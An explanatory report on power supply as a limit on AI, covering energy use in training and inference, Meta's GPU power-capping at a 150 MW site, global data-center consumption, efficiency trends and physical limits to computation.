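# Power Supply as a Limit on AI Systems: Energy Draw, Batteries and Computing Capacity

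## How much power do AI systems draw, and how is it measured?

Computers use electricity both to train and to run artificial intelligence (AI) models. Training is a long computation in which a model learns from data. Running the finished model to answer requests is called inference. Most of this work happens in data centers, which are buildings full of specialized chips, most commonly graphics processing units (GPUs). Some of it happens in cars, phones and robots that carry their own batteries.

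The largest AI sites now draw as much electricity as a big city. Engineers at Meta, which builds such sites, write in *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) that power has overtaken the supply of AI chips as the main limit on AI development. Other analysts dispute that. The argument is hard to follow without knowing what each published figure for "AI power" covers. A figure may refer to a chip, a server or a whole site, and either to the power the equipment could draw or to the power it does draw.

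### Power, energy and computation

Power is the rate at which a device uses or delivers energy, measured in watts (W). A system's draw is the power it takes at a given moment. An LED bulb draws about 10 W and a microwave oven about 1,000 W, or one kilowatt (kW). A megawatt (MW) is a million watts and a gigawatt (GW) is a billion. Seattle uses about 1 GW on average, according to calculations in *What you need to know about AI data centers* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI computing.

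Energy is power multiplied by time. A 10 W bulb that burns for an hour uses 10 watt-hours (Wh). Physicists prefer the joule (J), which is one watt for one second, so 1 Wh is 3,600 J. An average American household uses around 29,000 Wh a day (Ostrovsky, 2026, *What you need to know about AI energy use*), which is equivalent to a steady draw of about 1.2 kW.

A computing job can draw more power but use less energy. *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node* (2024) gives an example from training an image classifier on a single GPU server. When the batch size (the number of images the model processes at each step) was raised from 512 to 4,096, the server's average draw rose by 1 kW, but the job used only a quarter of the energy because it finished much sooner.

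A battery is limited in both energy and power. Its capacity is the energy it holds when full, in watt-hours, and its power rating is the maximum rate at which it can deliver that energy. Its charge rate is the power at which it takes in energy. Ignoring losses, a 60 kWh car battery takes six hours to fill from empty on a 10 kW charger. One megawatt-hour would power that average household for over a month, but a large 100 MW data center for only 36 seconds.

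Engineers count AI computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single sum or multiplication, and measure computing speed in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Training a recent leading model takes around 10^26 FLOP. Ostrovsky calculates that this would take some 400 million years if everyone on Earth did one operation a second. "Compute" usually means computing power, or the amount of computation done with it. Since chips differ in speed, analysts often convert a mixed stock of them into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same total computing speed.

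Energy efficiency is the amount of useful computation done per joule. Because a watt is one joule per second, this equals computing speed per watt. The efficiency of AI hardware improves by roughly 40% a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, but demand for computation has grown faster.

These terms help distinguish shortages of power, stored energy and time, which people often confuse. A data center's equipment and its grid connection, the approved link to the public electricity network, limit how much power it can draw. It can run under that limit for years and use enormous amounts of energy, but it cannot go faster. A walking robot's battery may deliver plenty of power but run out of stored energy after a few hours. A developer may have the money, the chips and a finished building but still have to wait years for a grid connection or a power plant, even in a country that generates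 plenty of electricity overall.

### From the grid to the chip

The Meta paper describes how electricity moves through a working site with 83,000 Nvidia GB200 GPUs in five buildings of about 30 MW each. Power from the public grid is converted to a different voltage and then reaches a main switchboard rated at around 3 MW. Planners reserve 2.7 MW of that for computing equipment and 0.3 MW for cooling and other machinery. Smaller switchboards divide the power among panels of up to 197.5 kW, and each panel feeds several racks, the tall cabinets that hold the servers. In the rack, power supplies convert alternating current to direct current, losing about 4% of the power. Voltage regulators then lower the voltage for individual components, with further losses.

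One of these racks has 36 GPUs. The planners assumed that each would be capped at 960 W, below the maker's rating of 1,200 W, which gives 34.6 kW for the GPUs and their memory. The switches that link the GPUs inside the rack take another 9.4 kW, ordinary processors and their memory take 3.6 kW, and the power supplies waste 2.2 kW. Smaller items bring the total to about 56 kW. Ardestani and colleagues budget only 49.2 kW for the rack because they expect that the parts will rarely all peak at once. After measuring the draw of the installed racks, they raised the limit per GPU to 1,020 W. Outside the rack, the network that joins all the racks into one machine needs about another 5.5 kW per rack.

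Nearly all of this electricity ends up as heat, and removing the heat takes more electricity. A rack in a conventional data center draws about 10 kW, and fans and air conditioning can remove the resulting heat. An AI rack can draw over 100 kW in the same half square meter of floor space, so operators pump liquid through metal plates on the chips. The liquid transfers the heat to a water circuit, which releases it outdoors.

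A data center's power draw can be measured as IT power, which covers only the computing equipment, or as facility power, which also includes cooling, lighting and electrical losses. The ratio of facility power to IT power is called power usage effectiveness (PUE). PUE is normally averaged over a year, but planners also need it for the worst hour, when a site runs at full load.

GPUs draw about 40% of a facility's power and more than half of a server's, according to a breakdown by Epoch AI. To get the facility's total, it multiplies the GPUs' power by 1.53 for the rest of the server, by 1.14 for other IT equipment such as network switches, and by 1.4 for cooling and losses at peak operation.

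| What one counts | Draw for every 1,000 W of GPU | GPUs' share |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs only | 1,000 W | 100% |
| Servers | 1,530 W | 65% |
| All IT equipment | 1,744 W | 57% |
| Whole facility | 2,442 W | 41% |

The server and network factors come from Nvidia's specifications for its GB200 systems, not from measurement, but the Meta site offers a rough check. At the planned limit of 960 W each, its 83,000 GPUs would draw 80 MW, or 53% of an IT budget of 150 MW. At the later limit of 1,020 W, they would draw 85 MW, or 56%, compared with 57% in the table.

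Estimates differ most on cooling. In *How much electricity does AI consume?*, data scientist Hannah Ritchie estimates that GPUs use 50% to 60% of the facility's energy at the biggest cloud companies' sites. Replacing the peak factor of 1.4 with 1.2, which Epoch AI assumes for companies like Google and Amazon, raises the GPUs' share to 48%, close to the bottom of that range. Reaching 60% would also require servers whose other components use a smaller share of the power, since on Epoch AI's figures even a site with no cooling would only reach 57%. The figures also depend on how cooling equipment is classified. Meta's planners set aside just a ninth as much power for machinery as for IT, but they count the fans in the racks, and some liquid-cooling cabinets beside them, as IT.

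There is also a gap between the most power equipment can draw and what it actually draws. Makers publish a thermal design power for each chip, the most it should draw under full load, and many estimates multiply that rating by the number of chips. Servers in large training runs average 70% to 80% of their rated maximum, according to *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (2026). How busy the GPUs are is a poor guide to how much power a server draws. In the 2024 server measurements, the GPUs were 93% busy while training a version of Meta's Llama model, but the server drew a median of 7.9 kW, well below its rating.

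Even site owners have trouble measuring power draw accurately. Ardestani and colleagues compared the meters built into their racks' power supplies with an oscilloscope on one rack and with sensors on the power panels, and found that the meters consistently read too high. To correct for this, they took the 70th percentile of each minute's readings instead of the maximum. Outsiders have less data. When Epoch AI knows how many chips a site has, it multiplies that number by the server power draw per chip. Otherwise, it infers the power from cooling equipment visible in satellite images. Epoch AI says that about 80% of its estimates of a site's IT power fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

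### The energy of a training run

Two formulas lead from an amount of computation to an electricity demand:

energy = FLOP ÷ useful FLOP per joule

average power = energy ÷ duration

An H100 has a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP/s in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. The chip spends part of its time waiting for data from memory or from other chips, so a realistic useful speed for a large run is 4×10^14 FLOP/s.

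This example uses a run of 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 H100s, each of which does 4×10^14 useful FLOP/s and accounts for 1.3 kW. Nvidia rates the chip itself at 700 W, and the rest is its share of the power for the server, the network and supporting machines. Meta's planning table allows 150 MW of IT power for 108,000 H100s, or 1.4 kW each. The results here are therefore for IT power.

Together the chips do 4×10^19 FLOP/s, so the run lasts 2.5 million seconds, or 694 hours (29 days). The cluster draws 100,000 × 1.3 kW = 130 MW, so the run uses 90 gigawatt-hours (GWh).

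The energy can also be calculated from the chips' efficiency. Each chip does 4×10^14 useful FLOP/s on 1,300 W, or 3.1×10^11 useful FLOP per joule. At that rate, 10^26 FLOP takes 3.25×10^14 J, which is again 90 GWh. Over 2.5 million seconds, the average power is 130 MW.

The second route makes it clearer that the number of chips does not affect the energy used. With 50,000 H100s, the run would draw 65 MW, last 58 days and still use 90 GWh, provided the smaller cluster ran equally well. A limit on power therefore slows a training run of a given size but does not rule it out, though in a competitive industry the delay may matter nearly as much. Facility power is 1.2 to 1.4 times IT power, so the original run would need 156 to 182 MW at the site's meter if cooling ran at its peak level throughout.

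The best-documented recent training run to compare with these formulas is that of Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. Epoch AI estimates that it took about 5×10^26 FLOP on about 100,000 H100-equivalents, which matches the example above but with five times the computation. The formulas give 450 GWh for this run. Epoch AI's own estimate, cited in Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026), is 0.31 terawatt-hours (TWh), or 310 GWh.

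The published figure is about a third lower. If it also covers cooling, as the estimates in that article generally do, the like-for-like gap is closer to a factor of two. The one-third gap would close if the chips did 5.8×10^14 useful FLOP/s instead of 4×10^14 at the same draw, which is possible if part of the run used faster, lower-precision arithmetic. But xAI has not published the inputs, and the computation is itself an outside estimate. Agreement within a factor of two is about what one should expect from this method.

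Ostrovsky compares the energy used in the Grok 4 run with what a town of 4,000 Americans uses in a year. The comparison is accurate only if one counts all their energy, including fuel for cars and heating. If one counts only electricity, the run's energy would equal the yearly use of about 25,000 people.

The final training run uses only part of the energy needed to develop a model. Developers use far more computation on experiments, failed attempts and models they never release than on the final run. At the three companies for which Epoch AI has figures (OpenAI and the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai), final training runs made up less than a quarter of research and development spending on compute. If energy use is proportional to spending, developing a model takes more than four times the electricity of its final training run.

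### World totals and the largest sites

The most direct estimate of AI's total power capacity comes from chip sales. Epoch AI took the number of AI chips that Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei had sold, multiplied it by each chip's rated power, and then multiplied by 2.5 to account for servers, networks and cooling. The result is about 30 GW of facility power at the end of 2025, roughly the peak demand of New York State. Ostrovsky still describes the total as "tens of gigawatts" in mid-2026.

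All the chips together would need 30 GW if they ran at full load at the same time. Epoch AI guesses that 16 million of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were in operation, assuming that installation takes about three months. Scaling the 30 GW in proportion gives 24 GW for the chips in operation, but they draw less than their rated power.

The usual source for data on actual energy consumption is the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body. Data centers of every kind used 485 TWh in 2025, 17% more than the year before, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. This is about 1.5% of the world's electricity. Sites that focus on AI used 155 TWh of the 485 TWh, according to IEA data reported by Our World in Data, and their consumption grew by 50% in the year. The remaining two thirds went to other services,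 such as email and video streaming.

Dividing these amounts by the 8,760 hours in a year gives an average power of 55 GW for all data centers and just under 18 GW for the AI-focused ones. The 18 GW is compatible with the 30 GW because it is an average over a year of fast growth, while the 30 GW is the capacity at the end of that year. The chip count also includes AI chips in mixed-use buildings that the IEA may not class as AI-focused.

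Other estimates are considerably higher. S&P Global, a data company, puts the total for 2025 at 788 TWh. This includes cryptocurrency mining, which probably uses 150 to 200 TWh and explains almost two thirds of the difference from the IEA's figure. S&P Global also starts from the capacity of data centers and assumes how heavily their owners use it, while the IEA tries to estimate the equipment's consumption more directly. The difference that remains after accounting for mining is a fair indication of how uncertain these totals are.

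Newer numbers are available only for capacity. In its World Energy Outlook of November 2026, the IEA puts the capacity of all the world's data centers at 120 GW, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*. The agency also uses satellites to track 93 large AI sites that are under construction or expanding. Their combined capacity rose from under 2 GW to 17 GW in two years. This figure excludes all smaller or older sites, so it is not a new world total for AI.

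Data centers' electricity demand is very unevenly spread. They use about 5% of electricity in the United States, more than 20% in Ireland and over a quarter in Virginia, so they can put a heavy load on one grid even though their global share is small.

The largest AI site in November 2026 was Amazon's site for the AI developer Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, with about 1,037 MW of IT power, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). xAI's Colossus 2 followed with 946 MW, and OpenAI's Stargate site at Abilene, Texas, with 824 MW. By comparison, San Diego draws about 800 MW on average. The figures for the AI sites are capacities already in operation, though a site may not use all of its capacity at a given moment.

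The ranking of the three sites is uncertain. If the estimate for New Carlisle is off by a factor of up to 1.4 in either direction, the true figure could be anywhere from 740 to 1,450 MW. The ranking also depends on whether the sites are compared by IT power or facility power. Epoch AI's default ratio of facility to IT power is 1.2 for Amazon and 1.4 for companies other than the cloud giants, which gives a facility power of about 1,240 MW for New Carlisle and about 1,320 MW for Colossus 2. Epoch AI's earlier post *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) used a typical ratio of 1.3 and reported sites by facility power, so the group's 2025 and 2026 figures need to be converted before they are compared.

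The power draw of sites has grown mainly because developers install more chips. Epoch AI finds that the draw per GPU in training has risen by only a few percent a year.

### A chatbot reply and an agent task

Single requests use little energy by comparison. Google reported in 2025 that the median text prompt to its Gemini model used 0.24 Wh, as much as a microwave oven uses in about a second. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave 0.34 Wh for an average ChatGPT query but did not explain the number. Epoch AI independently estimated that a typical ChatGPT query used 0.3 Wh.

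The training formula can be used to check the published figures. Ostrovsky estimates that a reply takes over 100 trillion (10^14) operations. At the efficiency of the H100 run above, 10^14 FLOP would take 325 J, or 0.09 Wh, of IT energy. The published figures are roughly three times that, which is plausible because a model produces its answer piece by piece and has to fetch data from memory each time, so the chips do less useful arithmetic per joule than in training. Cooling also adds to the total.

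Estimates of the energy used per query are higher when they include the energy that went into developing the model. Ostrovsky includes a share of that energy and estimates about 0.6 Wh for a reply to a 100-word message on a free chatbot. Even at that rate, a household would have to send over 400 messages a day to raise its electricity use by 1%. The length of the input affects the estimate more than whether development energy is included. Epoch AI estimates 2.5 Wh for a query with 7,500 words of input and 40 Wh for one with 75,000.

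An AI agent plans a task, calls other software and checks its own results, which requires running its model many times. The IEA's estimates assume four to six model calls per request. They are based on benchmark tests of openly available models rather than data from commercial services, and they count only the energy used by the GPUs.

| Request | Energy | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Median Gemini text prompt, 2025 | 0.24 Wh | Servers and cooling |
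| 100-word message to a free chatbot, 2026 | 0.6 Wh | The reply and a share of development |
| Query with 75,000 words of input | 40 Wh | Servers and cooling |
| Agent request without reasoning | 1.1 Wh | GPUs only |
| Agent request with reasoning | 50 Wh | GPUs only |

"Reasoning" here means that the model writes out long intermediate steps before it answers, and those steps account for most of the energy. Ritchie doubles the last figure to 100 Wh to cover the whole facility; Epoch AI's peak factor of 2.44 would make it 122 Wh. At Ritchie's 100 Wh per task, someone who gives an agent four such tasks an hour for six hours a day uses 2.4 kWh a day, about as much as one tumble dryer load and 7% of the average American's daily electricity use.

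An agent that works for hours on a software project makes far more than six calls, so it can use more than 100 Wh. The company figures all date from 2025, and they may now be too high because the IEA says the energy used for a given AI task has been falling at least tenfold a year. The figures are best read as orders of magnitude: tenths of a watt-hour for a chat reply, and tens or hundreds of watt-hours for a demanding agent request.

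Chatbot queries account for only a small fraction of the electricity that AI-focused data centers use. Ten billion queries a day, about the number of Google searches, at a generous 1 Wh each would use 3.65 TWh a year, or around 2% of the 155 TWh that these data centers used in 2025. Ritchie calls the remainder the "missing" energy puzzle. She does not doubt the total, which the IEA derives from server shipments rather than query counts. Her best guess is that most of the electricity goes to AI that people hardly notice they are using, such as search summaries, social media feeds, advertising and translation, with smaller shares going to video generation and business software. AI developers' experiments must also use some of it. The companies know how they divide their computing power among these uses, but they do not publish the breakdown.

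## How much computing can a fixed power supply support?

A site with a fixed power supply can run fewer chips at full power or more at reduced power. Meta faced this choice at its 150 MW site six to twelve months before the GB200 was generally available, when it had only forecasts of the chip's performance. The right choice depends on how much a chip slows down when its operator limits its power. Over the years, better chips and software also let the same supply support more computing.

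### Power as a budget

Ardestani and colleagues treat the choice as an optimization problem with two equations:

N(p) = P_total ÷ g(p)

T(p) = N(p) × f(p) = P_total × f(p) ÷ g(p)

Here p is the power limit that the operator sets for each GPU, and P_total is the IT power of the whole site. The function g(p) is the power that the site must set aside for each GPU, including a share of the power for other equipment, and N(p) is the number of GPUs that fit within P_total, rounded down. The function f(p) is the speed of one GPU on real training work, and T(p) is the total output of the site. Because P_total is fixed, the site does the most computing at the power limit where performance per watt, f(p) ÷ g(p), is highest.

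Meta's planners break g(p) down further:

g(p) = δ × (p + P_fix ÷ n_r + P_net)

P_fix is the power for everything in a rack except the GPUs, n_r is the number of GPUs in the rack (36), and P_net is each GPU's share of the power for the network between racks. The factor δ, about 0.9, accounts for the parts rarely all peaking at once. The published equation divides by δ, but the planners' rack budget multiplies by it, as this explanation requires. The difference does not affect which limit is best, because δ is a constant factor.

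Each GPU comes with processors, switches and network equipment, and their part of g(p) is about the same at any limit. Halving the limit therefore makes room for fewer than twice as many GPUs. Meta's rack budget is 56.2 kW with GPUs at their maximum of 1,200 W and 49.6 kW with GPUs at 960 W, so lowering the limit by 20% saves only 12% of the rack's power.

### How much speed a lower limit costs

Lowering a chip's power limit can increase the total computing that a fixed supply supports, because the chip's speed falls more slowly than its power draw. A chip needs a higher voltage to run at a higher clock speed, and the energy needed to charge its wires grows with the square of the voltage. The last few percent of speed therefore require the most additional power.

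Training also includes a lot of work that extra power does not speed up. The GB200's memory bandwidth, the rate at which it can fetch data from its own memory, stays constant when the power limit drops from 1,200 W to 1,000 W, then falls by 15% when the limit drops to 800 W. Exchanging data with other GPUs takes about as long at any of these limits. The limit also has little effect on matrix multiplications with fewer than about 1,500 operations per byte of data, because they do not use the chip's full speed.

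Meta simulated large training jobs to combine these effects. The table compares the results with GPUs running at 1,200 W. The number of GPUs is calculated here from the other two columns.

| Limit per GPU | Speed of each GPU | GPUs that fit | Output of the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,200 W | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1,000 W | 95% | 115% | 109% |
| 900 W | 88% | 120% | 106% |

Lowering each GPU's power limit from 1,000 W to 900 W makes room for 5% more GPUs but slows each of them by 7%, so total output falls. The best limit is near 1,000 W, and Meta planned for 960 W, or 80% of the maximum. Total output changes little near the peak, so the lower limit hardly reduces it. A low figure is also safer to plan with, because an operator can raise the limits of installed GPUs much more easily than it can find room for more racks.

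In Meta's planning table, the site could support 74,000 GPUs at 1,200 W or 86,000 at 960 W. The 86,000 would produce more in total as long as each GPU lost less than 14% of its speed at the lower power (1 − 74 ÷ 86). The planners expected a loss of only 4%, from 2.5 times the speed of an H100 to 2.4 times. The 86,000 GPUs would then do the work of about 82,600 running at 1,200 W, 11% to 12% more than the 74,000.

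These inputs are rounded, so the result is less exact than it looks. Speeds of "2.4" and "2.5" are consistent with a loss of between 0% and 8%, and an 8% loss would reduce the gain to 7%. The rack budgets also suggest a break-even loss of 12% instead of 14%. In its final account, Meta reports a gain of 10%.

The site ended up with 83,000 GPUs because of other constraints, such as the number of connections its network switches could handle. Later raising the limit to 1,020 W made the GPUs 2% to 3% faster.

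The best power limit depends on the chip and the job. *Architectural Trade-offs in the Energy-Efficient Era* (2026) reports tests of H100 and H200 GPUs on 64-bit matrix multiplication. Raising the limit from 200 W to 400 W made both chips much faster, but between 500 W and 700 W each step added only about 10%. At the same limit, the H200 was slightly slower than the H100 because its memory used more of the power, leaving less for arithmetic.

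Too low a power limit can also waste energy. *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026) describes inference tests on Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs at limits from 300 W to 600 W. With a single reasoning request, the GPUs produced 48 tokens (pieces of words) per second at every limit from 400 W up, because they were mostly waiting for memory. At 300 W they slowed to less than a third of that speed and used 2.5 times as much energy per token. But when the same system served four requests per second, it used the least energy per token at 300 W, 4% less than at 400 W. An operator that handles both kinds of work needs a different limit for each.

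Meta's model also leaves out the price of chips. Meta would buy 16% more GPUs to get 11% or 12% more output, based on the planning figures. That makes sense if power is scarcer than chips. A company with plenty of power and few chips should run every chip at maximum power.

Some buyers seem to want more power per chip. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance to ward hyperscalers off AMD Instinct* describes a 500 W increase in the maximum power of Nvidia's next GPU, to 2,300 W. One reason to want this is that running a job on fewer, faster GPUs puts less load on the network. This fits Meta's equations, in which the best power limit for a GPU rises with the power each GPU needs for networking and other overhead.

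### Stranded power and the slowest chip

The equations treat the site's power as a single pool, but each switchboard and panel has its own limit. One switchboard can be full while another has spare capacity. Engineers call this spare capacity "stranded" when the site cannot use it.

At Meta's site, the planned load leaves an average of 160 kW unused on each 3 MW main switchboard, but 13% of the switchboards have less than 50 kW left. Across 60 switchboards, the unused capacity adds up to about 9.6 MW, which would be enough for over 5,000 more GPUs at the site's average of 1.8 kW of IT power each. Ardestani and colleagues put the stranded share at 5% to 10% of the site's power. Moving storage and ordinary server racks would free some of it, but moving GPU racks would mean re-laying the optical fiber that connects them.

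Raising the power limits only on switchboards with spare capacity does not speed up a large training job, because its GPUs work in step. Each GPU processes its share of the data and exchanges results with the others, and none can start the next step until all have finished. A GPU with a higher limit would finish sooner and then wait longer for the slowest one. The fullest switchboard therefore limits the speed of the whole job.

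The same thing happens when a switchboard is overloaded and some GPUs have to cut their draw. Suppose that 1,000 GPUs on one switchboard run a single job at 1,000 W each, and the switchboard has to shed 10 kW. If every GPU cuts its draw by 10 W, the job barely slows. If 100 of them instead cut their draw by 100 W each, to 900 W, they lose 7% of their speed on Meta's curve. The other 900 GPUs have to wait for them, so the whole job runs 7% slower.

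Meta wrote a program called Dimmer to spread such cuts. When a switchboard or panel reaches 97% of its power limit, Dimmer gradually lowers the power limits of GPUs in all the racks connected to it. It acts on seven-second averages, since circuit breakers tolerate short overloads. A panel can run 10% over its rating for 17 minutes, but at 40% over it trips within a minute. Dimmer slows small jobs first, because throttling part of a very large job could leave tens of thousands of GPUs idling elsewhere.

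To test Dimmer, the engineers lowered one device's limit by 22% and started a demanding high-priority job. Dimmer lowered the GPUs running lower-priority jobs to their minimum limit, which cut the average draw of their servers by about 7%. It restored the normal limits six minutes after the surge ended. If a server loses contact with Dimmer, it returns to a preset safe limit.

Using some of the stranded power in this way added about 2% to the site's output. Planning for lower limits added 10% and raising them after measurement added another 2%, for a total gain of about 14% over a site of 1,200 W GPUs. Software that smooths swings in the site's draw reduces this gain when it is switched on, slowing a job by less than 3%.

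Nvidia advertises larger gains. In one of its examples, fixed rack budgets leave 170 kW of a 540 kW supply unused, and shifting power between racks as needed makes room for one more rack. The company offers software for this and promises up to 40% more GPUs on the same site power, or up to 30% more from running a 500 MW facility at a more efficient setting. These figures are for the number of GPUs, and computing output rises by less if the added GPUs have to run below full speed, as at Meta's site.

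### How fast efficiency improves

Meta's planning table also shows that a megawatt of IT power supports 1.9 times as much computing with the newer GB200s as with H100s. In the table, 150 MW supports 108,000 H100s, or 720 per megawatt. With GB200s at 960 W, each megawatt provides as much computing as about 1,370 H100s. Nvidia announced the two chips two years apart, so the gain is 38% a year.

That is close to the long-term trend. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) reports that the efficiency of leading AI chips doubles every two years. The figure is for peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic and counts only the chip's own power. By this measure, an H100 does 1.4×10^12 FLOP per joule. It did only 3.1×10^11 FLOP per joule in the training example above, which used a realistic speed and included the power of the surrounding equipment.

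In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) found that the peak efficiency of the world's leading AI supercomputers, after accounting for cooling and electrical losses, improved by 34% a year from 2019 to 2025. Almost all of this came from new chips. Better cooling and power delivery contributed less than 5% a year because these losses were already small. The IEA's *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026) reports that the efficiency of leading chips improved by 30% to 40% a year over the past decade, but that progress is gradually slowing as transistors get harder to shrink.

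Part of the gain in hardware efficiency comes from lower-precision arithmetic, which stores each number in fewer bits and so needs simpler circuits and moves less data. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, assume that the energy ideally needed for a multiplication grows with the square of the number of bits, so a 4-bit multiplication could take a sixteenth of the energy of a 16-bit one. They also cite a slower trend for GPUs in 32-bit arithmetic, where efficiency doubles every 2.7 years, or grows 29% a year. Developers cannot rely on lower precision indefinitely, because a 4-bit format has few bits left to remove.

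Software improves faster than hardware. According to research cited by the IEA, the computation needed for a language model of a given quality halves about every eight months, a 2.8-fold gain per year. Developers also save energy by answering many requests together, reusing earlier results and running the finished model at lower precision. Gains from chips and software multiply, so a 1.4-fold gain from chips and a 2.8-fold gain from models would cut the energy needed for a given result to about a quarter in a year, before counting any improvement in how companies serve their models.

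| What is measured | Improvement per year |
|---|---|
| Peak efficiency of GPUs, 32-bit arithmetic | 1.3× |
| Peak efficiency of leading AI supercomputers, with cooling | 1.34× |
| Peak efficiency of leading AI chips, 16-bit arithmetic | 1.4× |
| Computation for a given level of performance | 2.8× |
| Energy per AI task | 10× or more |
| Energy per Gemini text prompt, year to May 2025 | 33× |

The last two rows, both from the IEA, combine hardware, models and the way companies run them, so they measure something different from the first three. A planner should use the chip trend to estimate how many operations a megawatt will support, but the task figures are more useful for estimating how many chatbot replies it will support.

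Chip makers' figures are often higher still. Nvidia reports in *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* that, on the DeepSeek V4 Pro model, its GB300 system produces up to 15 times as much output per megawatt as the H100's generation, and the newer Vera Rubin system produces up to 30 times as much as the GB300. On another model, Kimi K2-Thinking, Nvidia's data sheet gives Vera Rubin an advantage of up to 10 times over the GB200. The results depend heavily on the model and on how quickly each user must get an answer. Each "up to" figure applies to the most favorable conditions, so the 15-fold and 30-fold gains can't be multiplied to predict a 450-fold gain.

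Software updates alone raised performance per watt on DeepSeek V4 by up to five times in a single month, according to Nvidia's *Why Performance per Watt Is the Ultimate Metric for AI Infrastructure Efficiency*. New models usually have a lot of room for tuning at first, so this pace is unlikely to last.

### Physical limits

Physics sets a minimum energy for ordinary computation. According to Landauer's principle, named after the physicist Rolf Landauer, erasing one bit of information releases at least this much heat:

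E = k_B × T × ln 2

Here k_B is Boltzmann's constant (1.38×10^-23 J per kelvin), T is the temperature in kelvins, and ln 2 is about 0.693. At room temperature (300 K), the minimum is 2.87×10^-21 J. Logic gates in today's best chips typically release about 100,000 times as much, according to *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration, Part II* (2026).

A rough calculation for the H100 gives a similar gap. At peak efficiency, the chip uses 7×10^-13 J per 16-bit operation, which is the Landauer minimum for erasing about 240 million bits. Ho and colleagues estimate that a basic 16-bit multiplier needs around 4,800 transistors. If each transistor erased one bit per operation at the Landauer minimum, the chip would be about 50,000 times as efficient as it is now.

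No practical machine will close that gap. *Energy-Time-Accuracy Tradeoffs in Thermodynamic Computing* (2026) explains that a computer could reach the Landauer limit only if it stayed in thermal equilibrium throughout, and that any computation that finishes in a finite time uses more energy. Storing a bit reliably also takes perhaps 10 to 100 times the minimum energy, because with less, random heat would flip it too often. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) treats such limits as conceptual yardsticks far beyond current hardware.

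Ho and colleagues therefore estimated a practical limit for CMOS, the technology behind nearly all digital chips. They split the energy of one operation into two parts:

energy per FLOP = Q_S × N_T + C_L × L × N × V²

The first part is the energy for switching transistors, where Q_S is the energy lost per switch and N_T is the number of switches per operation. The second is the energy for charging the wires between them, which depends on the wires' capacitance per meter (C_L), their average length (L), the number charged per operation (N) and the voltage (V). At the midpoints of the estimated ranges, the wires use about four times as much energy as the transistors. Smaller transistors use less energy per switch, but the capacitance of a meter of wire has barely changed in over a decade.

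None of these values is known precisely. The minimum number of transistor switches per 4-bit operation, for example, could be anywhere from 30 to 3,000. Ho and colleagues sampled each value at random from a range like this and got a central estimate of 4.7×10^15 4-bit operations per joule, equivalent to 2.9×10^14 16-bit operations. That is about 200 times the H100's peak efficiency. One standard deviation is a factor of five, so the limit could easily be as low as 40 or as high as 1,000 times the H100's peak.

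If chips became 40% more energy-efficient each year, they would reach the central estimate of the limit about 16 years after the H100, around 2038. They would reach a limit of 40 times the H100's efficiency in 2033, and a limit of 1,000 times in about 2043. At the central estimate, a megawatt would do the work of nearly 150,000 H100s if the rest of the equipment improved as much as the chips, compared with about 1,370 for Meta's GB200s.

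The estimate excludes several technologies that might go further, including optical links, analog chips, designs that compute inside the memory, and reversible logic. Reversible logic recovers most of the energy stored in a circuit instead of releasing it as heat, and Landauer's minimum does not apply to it in the same way. Optical links are the closest to large-scale use. They reduce the energy spent on moving data, which takes up a growing share of AI systems' total. The IEA reports that they are entering production for connections between racks and expects connections between chips to follow from 2027 or 2028.

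### Does efficiency reduce power use?

Greater efficiency can mean the same computing for less power or more computing for the same power. In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that better steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal, because they made steam power worth using for more purposes. Economists use the term "rebound" for the share of an expected saving that extra use cancels out. When the rebound exceeds 100%, total use rises, and they call this the Jevons paradox.

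At a site with a fixed power supply and more work than it can handle, the rebound is 100%, meaning that all the power saved goes to more computing. Meta's planners used the power saved by lower power limits to run more GPUs, and the site's power budget stayed the same.

Across the industry, electricity use has grown even though each task needs less energy. If AI-focused data centers had used all their electricity for the same kinds of tasks as before, a tenfold drop in energy per task and 50% growth in consumption in 2025 would mean 15 times as many tasks. According to the IEA, major AI companies reported only three times as many active users and five times as much revenue. Heavier tasks, such as reasoning and agents, probably account for much of the difference, together with training.

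Pilz and colleagues found that from 2019 to 2025, the computing speed of the leading AI supercomputers grew 2.5-fold a year, while their power needs doubled each year. Without better efficiency, the same growth in speed would have required power to grow about 2.5-fold a year. It is unknown whether companies would have paid for that or settled for slower growth. The findings do not prove that efficiency caused the growth in power use, because AI companies were also competing to build more capable models and might have bought as much power with less efficient chips. Ostrovsky attributes the rise in energy use mainly to larger models, which are more capable and so attract more customers.

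Lower electricity bills can explain only a small part of the growth. Ho and colleagues calculated that an H100 running at full power for five years would use about $3,000 of electricity, against a purchase price of $30,000 in 2023. Halving its energy use would reduce the combined cost by less than 5%. The rebound argument is much stronger for improvements that also save chip time. A model that needs half the computation for an answer also needs half the chips. The price of an answer can therefore fall by about half, and lower prices attract new uses.

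In the 2010s, digital services grew much faster than their electricity use because companies moved their computing from small, wasteful server rooms to large, more efficient cloud data centers. Mytton points out in *AI data center energy in 2026* that AI companies cannot repeat that step because they already use efficient facilities.

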